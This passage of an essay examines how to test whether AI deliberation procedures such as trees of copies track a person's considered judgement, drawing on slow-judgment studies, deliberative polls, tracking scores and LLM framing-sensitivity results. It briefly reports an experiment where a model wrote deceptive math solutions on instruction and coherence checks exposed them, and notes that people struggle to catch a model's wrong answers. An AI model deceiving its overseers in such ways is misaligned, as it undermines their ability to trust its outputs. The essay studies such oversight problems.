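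| A fact that emerges later | The procedure reasons well from the evidence it had | Anything about values |
| A group that deliberates in good conditions | The procedure responds to arguments on disputed questions as people do | What any one member would conclude alone, or with more time |

The first stand-in is the closest because it uses the official's own values, but it is slow. At a week per question, a hundred questions would take her nearly two years.

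A quicker test is to compare the procedure's answers with an expert's. In Ought's film-review experiment, people who had read the whole review supplied the answers that judges who saw only fragments should have reached. The test works if the expert and the non-expert would agree once they knew the same things. A transport economist who prefers plan B may know more than the official, but may also care less about tenants. If the procedure disagrees with the economist, we can't tell whether the difference in knowledge or the difference in values is responsible.

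Forecasts can test the procedure because later facts settle disputes about the right answer, and a model can't have memorised the outcome of something that hasn't happened yet. But a wrong forecast doesn't necessarily mean the procedure fails to track considered judgement. If a recession reduces tram ridership, for example, someone who had reflected for a century on today's evidence might also have forecast ridership wrongly.

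### What a few extra minutes change

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to predict people's slow judgements from their fast ones. They argued that imitating human decisions is a promising route to safe AI only if those decisions are deliberate. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* adds that this prediction problem resembles the first rounds of distillation, when the person has little help.

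The researchers collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people. In one task, people compared two quantities without looking anything up, for example judging whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the other, they judged whether a politician's statement was true, and could search the web. Each person gave a probability within 15 or 30 seconds, and could revise it over the next 60 or 90 seconds and again over a final three or six minutes. Even the slowest judgements therefore took no more than eight minutes.

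The slow answers were more accurate, but by less than the researchers had hoped. The table shows each method's average squared error in predicting the slow answers, so lower is better.

| Method | Political statements | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Regression on people's answers to the same question | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| The same, with about 97% of the slow answers removed from training | 0.127 | 0.114 |
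| Predict that everyone gives the true answer with certainty | 0.242 | 0.216 |

Quick judgements were a useful substitute for slow ones. On the political statements, the regression kept 71% of its advantage over always predicting 50% when only about 3% of the slow answers were available for training. On the estimates, it kept 60%. This is encouraging for anyone who can collect only a few slow judgements.

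In the last row, a program that was given every right answer, and predicted that everyone would give it with certainty, did much worse than one that always predicted 50%. This suggests that finding the right answer and predicting what a person will conclude are different skills, at least when the person has eight minutes. A high score against an answer key shows only that a procedure can find right answers.

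Evans and colleagues call their data a poor testbed. The typical person answered only about five questions in each task, so real differences between people could not be separated from noise. The regression ignored both who was answering and what the question said, so it could not help predict answers to a question that no human had yet answered. Evans and colleagues recommend tasks where more work keeps improving the answer, many more answers per person, and questions that aren't about objective facts. They had tried one such task, which asked volunteer researchers to rate how useful a paper would be for their own work, but too few took part. This was probably the most relevant task for the official's purposes, because the right answer depended on who was judging.

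### A weekend of argument

Deliberative polls allow more time and deal with questions on which values differ. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced information and a chance to argue, then survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a poll called America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. All but three finished. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions without attending.

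The conditions were a modest version of the ideal environment. Experts with opposing views checked the briefing materials. Participants discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13, led by moderators trained to hide their own opinions. They also put questions to panels of experts who disagreed. Everyone gave their final views in a confidential questionnaire, and nobody had to reach a consensus or vote in public.

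Many views changed a great deal. Support among Republicans for reducing the number of refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and their support for DACA, a programme that protects people who came to the United States illegally as children, rose from 36% to 61%. Democrats' support for DACA rose from 89% to 95%. The control group's views hardly changed. In earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the information changed their views little or not at all, which suggests that the discussion was essential. This is a problem for HCH, because the official's copies can't easily replace discussion with people who disagree with her, even though they can give her facts and arguments.

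In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues followed the same participants and averaged each person's views on the 26 most polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
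| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |

On these issues, between 72% and 85% of the average change had disappeared by the following July. The long-term effect on policy views, relative to the control group, seems to have vanished, although the participants voted differently from the control group a year later.

Should a procedure match the answers participants gave at the end of the weekend or the ones they gave in July? Fishkin and colleagues argue for the first, because participants gave those answers when the arguments were fresh, then went home to fading memories, their usual friends and a nasty election campaign. This is persuasive if the standard is judgement in good conditions, because the campaign was a much worse environment than the hotel. But the weekend could also have changed people's mood, with their real opinions returning once it wore off. The figures fit both accounts. Anyone who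 uses such a poll as a stand-in for considered judgement has to decide which answer counts before comparing it with the procedure's, or they will be tempted to choose the one that matches.

The poll also describes groups, so a procedure could predict every average correctly and still be wrong about each person whose views moved in the opposite direction to their party's.

### A tracking score

Suppose researchers have chosen a stand-in, say a month of reflection by the official on each of 100 yes-or-no questions. They could simply count how often the procedure agrees with it, but that figure would be hard to interpret. Her first answers already agree with her reflection on many questions, and even a second month of reflection wouldn't agree with the first on all of them. A *tracking score* can take both facts into account:

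tracking score = (P − F) / (R − F)

F is the number of questions on which her first answer matches the long reflection, P is the number on which the procedure matches it, and R is the number on which a second, separate long reflection matches it. The score is 0 if the procedure does no better than her first answers and 1 if it does as well as reflecting again.

In an invented example, her first answers match the long reflection on 70 questions, the procedure matches it on 80, and the repeated reflection matches it on 85. The score is (80 − 70) / (85 − 70) = 10/15, so the procedure closes two thirds of the achievable gap.

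R has to come from data, because people disagree with themselves. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in six different situations, then asked them again six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. The overall correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. In one situation 10% of people switched from one side of the scale to the other, and in another 20% did. According to a blog post about the study, Imperfect Cognitions' *How Stable Are Moral Judgments?* (2022), on average 49% of ratings changed at all, and in 14% of cases people made a judgement in one week that they did not make in the other.

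These changes don't seem to result from further thought. The researchers looked for three explanations and found no evidence for any of them. An earlier study, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), also found that people changing their minds for reasons could not easily explain the changes. Long reflection might produce steadier judgements than these quick ratings, or it might give judgements more opportunities to drift. Finding a value for R requires asking people to reflect twice, starting the second time without knowledge of the first reflection, which is hard to arrange when the same person does both.

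R is also not a strict maximum. A procedure that always gives the more likely verdict will match one of the official's reflections more often than a second reflection would, as with the 60:40 split on the eastern line. If each reflection reaches the more likely verdict 92% of the time, two reflections will agree on about 85% of questions, but the procedure will match 92% and score about 1.5 without being wiser than she is.

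The score becomes unreliable when F and R are close. If her first answers matched on 84 questions instead of 70, a single question would change the score by a whole point. So researchers need questions on which thinking changes her answer.

### The thirty questions that reflection reversed

The official reversed her first answer on 30 questions after reflection, and those are the questions she needs the procedure for. The table shows four invented procedures.

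| Procedure | Right on the 70 unchanged answers | Right on the 30 reversed answers | Total | Tracking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats her first answers | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Cautious | 70 | 10 | 80 | 0.67 |
| Bold | 55 | 25 | 80 | 0.67 |
| Always reverses her answer | 0 | 30 | 30 | −2.67 |

The cautious and bold procedures have the same total and the same score, but they make different errors. The cautious one changes ten of the official's answers, all of which reflection would also have changed, but misses 20 others. The bold one finds 25 of the 30 reversals but also changes 15 answers that reflection would have kept. The official might want the cautious procedure for routine decisions and the bold one as a source of challenges that she would then think about herself.

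The evidence for the two procedures also differs in strength. If a procedure's changes were as likely to hurt as to help, it would get ten out of ten right only about once in a thousand trials. It would get at least 25 out of 40 right about 8% of the time, so the bold procedure's result could plausibly be luck.

The last row shows why researchers must report both groups. On yes-or-no questions, a procedure that always contradicted her initial answer would score perfectly on the reversals.

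Some of the 30 reversals may be accidents of one particular month. Suppose the second reflection repeats 21 of them and also departs from her first answer on six of the other 70 questions, so that the two reflections agree on 85 questions, as in the example. The 21 repeated reversals are the best test, because she has twice reached an answer that differs from her first. On the 15 questions where her two reflections disagree, checking whether the procedure reports a disagreement makes more sense than checking which answer it gives.

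### Changing things that should not matter, and things that should

A tracking score needs long reflections, which are expensive. Some weaker tests need none.

Researchers can give the tree more and more resources and see whether its answers settle. If the verdict on the eastern line changes between a budget of a million operations and ten million, and changes back at a hundred million, then it depends on where somebody happened to stop, which would be a strong reason not to rely on it. But a settled answer is only weak evidence that the answer is right. If summaries made the harm to the tenants seem 10% smaller at each level, the harm would seem 12% as large after 20 levels and only about 0.5% as large after 50. The verdict would settle in favour of building because the harm to the tenants would seem too small to affect it.

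Researchers can also vary how they word a question and how the tree splits it. If splitting by cost first gives one verdict and splitting by people affected gives another, the verdict depends partly on the split. When a change wouldn't affect the official's conclusion on reflection but does change the procedure's verdict, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. So if the verdict changes on 20% of questions, the average error rate across the two versions must be at least 10%. The test gives no upper limit on the error rate, because a procedure whose verdicts never change could still be wrong every time.

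It would be unfair to expect the procedure to give the same answer under every wording if the official herself is sensitive to wording. To measure her sensitivity, researchers have to show her both wordings, because a study that gives each wording to different people can't show how many individuals would change their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make this argument in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, where they tested the same people on four kinds of framing.

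Changing the person, in contrast, should change the answers. Suppose a housing campaigner and a bus driver each reflect for a month and end up disagreeing on 20 questions. A tree of copies of either person should give that person's answers to most of these questions. If trained versions of the two trees give the same answers, the values probably come from the underlying model. Good deliberation does not erase all such differences. After the weekend of deliberation in Dallas, 95% of Democrats supported DACA but only 61% of Republicans did, so a procedure that brought everyone to the same view would fail to track some people's considered judgement.

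Finally, researchers can plant falsehoods. They might add a convincing but forged survey showing that 38 of the 40 homes are empty, then see whether the tree detects the forgery as often as the official does when she has a month to check. Experience with human overseers suggests that this test will be difficult. Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could be chance. If the assistants in a test are usually right, people would score well by agreeing with them.

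If the procedure failed this test, that would be a good reason not to use it for anything that somebody might want to manipulate. Passing would be reassuring only about falsehoods like the ones the testers planted, because the testers know where those flaws are, whereas nobody knows where the flaw is in an obfuscated argument.

### Does coherence show that answers are right?

If the tree's answers to hundreds of questions fit together, that seems to count in its favour. Qiu and colleagues have a theory of when it does. They measure the coherence of a set of answers by the probability that a model gives to the set as a whole. In their example, mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries, at 35% each, but 17.5% of people combine the two. Mayonnaise on both is the more coherent pair of answers because 30% of people choose it.

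The theory concerns a learner who has some questions with known correct answers and many without. The learner looks for a set of answers that fits the known ones and is also coherent. One result guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that the accuracy of the answers will be at least

1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

Here N is the number of known answers, and G is about 2D + 1.44, where D is the number of bits needed to describe the correct answers using the model's probabilities. A correct answer takes one bit if the model gives it a probability of 1/2, and three bits if the model gives it 1/8. With 10,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, the guarantee is about 80% if the correct answers take 100 bits and about 37% if they take 1,000. The main theorem also concerns a guaranteed minimum, which it shows is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that produces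 the correct answers. The researchers therefore recommend starting from a model trained on a lot of text.

This makes coherence useful evidence, but the conditions are hard to meet for idealised judgement. Nobody has observed an idealised judgement, so there are no known answers. Researchers could use the results of month-long reflections instead, but the guarantee would then cover only month-long reflections. A model trained on human writing would help if its probabilities resembled the official's reflective conclusions. But most writing records what people thought after an ordinary amount of thinking, so when long reflection would reverse an answer, the model is likely to assign the new answer a low probability. The guarantee is therefore weakest in these cases, which are the ones where she most needs it.

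Qiu and colleagues prove that their method improves a guaranteed minimum, but they acknowledge that this does not make it the best in practice, and they have not compared it with rival methods. In one of their small experiments, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to mathematics problems and, on instruction, deceptive ones. A tiny model that judged the solutions directly gave higher probabilities to the deceptive ones. When it instead measured how well the solutions to about five related problems fitted together, the honest ones scored higher. A lie that is plausible by itself may be hard to reconcile with the other answers. It is unclear whether this test would expose a model that had learned to deceive without instruction.

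In another experiment, a small model repeatedly revised its answers to school mathematics problems to make them more coherent. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Peak accuracy averaged 45.9% across runs and usually came near the middle of a run, so part of the gain was lost by the end. Some runs settled on a narrow set of coherent but poor answers. The researchers suggest stopping early, when accuracy or readability begins to decline. That is sensible for school mathematics, but nobody could see accuracy declining on the eastern line.

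The researchers consider the objection that a conspiracy theory can be coherent too. They reply that the model's knowledge rules out most coherent falsehoods, and that moral errors tend to come to light through incoherence, as when people saw that slavery conflicted with universal rights. This is partly right, but a defender of slavery could also restore coherence by denying that the rights were universal, and many did. Incoherence can show that some belief must be given up without showing which one. The researchers leave open whether the available evidence singles out one best equilibrium.

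### Steady models with unsteady verdicts

A procedure can also be consistent in one respect and not in another. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four language models from 2024 and 2025 decide who was at fault in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They then changed how the posts told the story, or how they asked the models for a verdict, while trying to keep the conflict the same.

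| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same post again) | 8.3% |
| Adding, removing or altering a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Adding a cue meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| Telling the story from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt | 22.5% |
| Giving the post with no instructions | 55.0% |

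Changing trivial details made no more difference than running the model again, but changing the point of view made a large difference. If point of view shouldn't affect who was at fault, then by the calculation above the models were wrong at least 12% of the time on average. That assumption is open to some doubt, since a reader may reasonably trust people less when they tell their own story.

The last three rows need caution because they come from a smaller sample with equal numbers of each kind of verdict, which contains a larger share of ambiguous cases than the forum does. For the last row, another model also had to infer the verdict from free-form advice, and human checkers doing the same task agreed with each other only 66% of the time.

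GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models when posts were repeated, giving the same verdict three times out of three on 96.1% of them. Yet moving the instructions changed 39% of its verdicts, so someone who tested it only by repetition would have thought its opinions were firmer than they were. Similarly, a tree may return the same verdict on the eastern line a hundred times because of how its workers' questions are presented.

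A small change to a post can change a model's verdict. In one post, a man asked whether he had been wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of tea with caffeine, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. When the post ended with the man saying he didn't think he had done anything wrong, those three blamed him.

Even models that reason at length before answering changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format changed. On posts where they rechecked their reasoning under every format, their verdicts agreed across formats only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% on posts where they never rechecked it. Hard cases probably cause both the rechecking and the instability. Newer models may be steadier, so anyone who builds a tree from them should measure this again. The official's question is the kind to worry about, because verdicts that no one or everyone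 was at fault changed far more often than verdicts that blamed one side.

### From days to centuries

A procedure that passes all these tests and has a high tracking score against a month of reflection must still be right about the outcome of a much longer reflection that nobody can observe.

Whether the evidence extends that far depends on how people's answers change as they think for longer. Suppose (again with invented figures) that 12 of the official's 100 answers change between six minutes and one hour of thought, six more between one hour and ten, and three more between ten hours and 100. A century contains nearly 880,000 hours, which is about four more tenfold steps. Over those steps, fewer than three more answers will change if the number of changes keeps halving, and about 12 will if it stays at three per step. But if in her twentieth year of thought she comes to doubt a principle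 behind 30 of her answers, all 30 could change, and no one could have predicted that from the first 100 hours.

The real data don't support a smooth curve. Evans and colleagues think of quick guesses as rough versions of slow answers, with the guesses improving as people take more time, but they note that someone doing a long calculation may have no idea of the answer until the end. The participants in Dallas changed their views within days and had mostly returned to their earlier ones ten months later, although their surroundings had also changed. A procedure that extrapolated the weekend's change would have badly mispredicted their views the following July.

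Researchers could test extrapolation in stages. They could develop the procedure using only answers that people gave within an hour, and see whether it predicts which ones a week of thought will reverse. Then they could develop it using the week-long answers and test it against answers given after a year. The most revealing questions would be those where people change their minds and later change them back, because a procedure that merely exaggerates the first change will get these wrong. Repeated success would be a fair reason to trust the procedure one step beyond the longest reflection tested, but trusting it four steps beyond would be a much bolder inference, particularly since a person's character may change over decades in ways that it doesn't over weeks.

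### From facts to values

Factual questions are much easier to mark than moral ones, so most of the evidence will probably be about them, but it is relevant to moral questions too. The official's view of the eastern line depends on how many people will use it, whether the tenants can find other homes nearby and what the city promised them. A tree that gets these facts wrong would probably reach her considered verdict only by luck. Some skills, such as noticing a contradiction or asking what has been left out, also help with both factual and moral questions.

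But success doesn't always carry over, even from one kind of factual question to another. In the study by Xu and colleagues, subtasks helped with looking up facts but not with detecting deception. Similarly, the coherence theory guarantees nothing if the new questions have nothing in common with the ones whose answers are known. The question of how to weigh forty lost homes against 10,000 shorter journeys has little in common with the question of how many people will ride the tram.

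A factual test also can't detect a difference in values, since a procedure could get every forecast right and still give tenants' interests half the weight the official does.

The remedy is to include questions of value in the tests from the beginning, using the person's own long reflection as a stand-in for their considered judgement. The eastern line could supply three kinds of question. The city can compare the ridership forecast with ticket sales a few years later. A housing lawyer can say whether the evictions would break an earlier promise. The official, a tenant and a commuter can each spend a month considering whether the line is worth losing forty homes, and their trees should then disagree where the three people do. If the procedure did well on the first two kinds of question but no better than the people's first answers on the third, the city could reasonably use it for forecasts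 and legal research and leave the decision about the homes to people.
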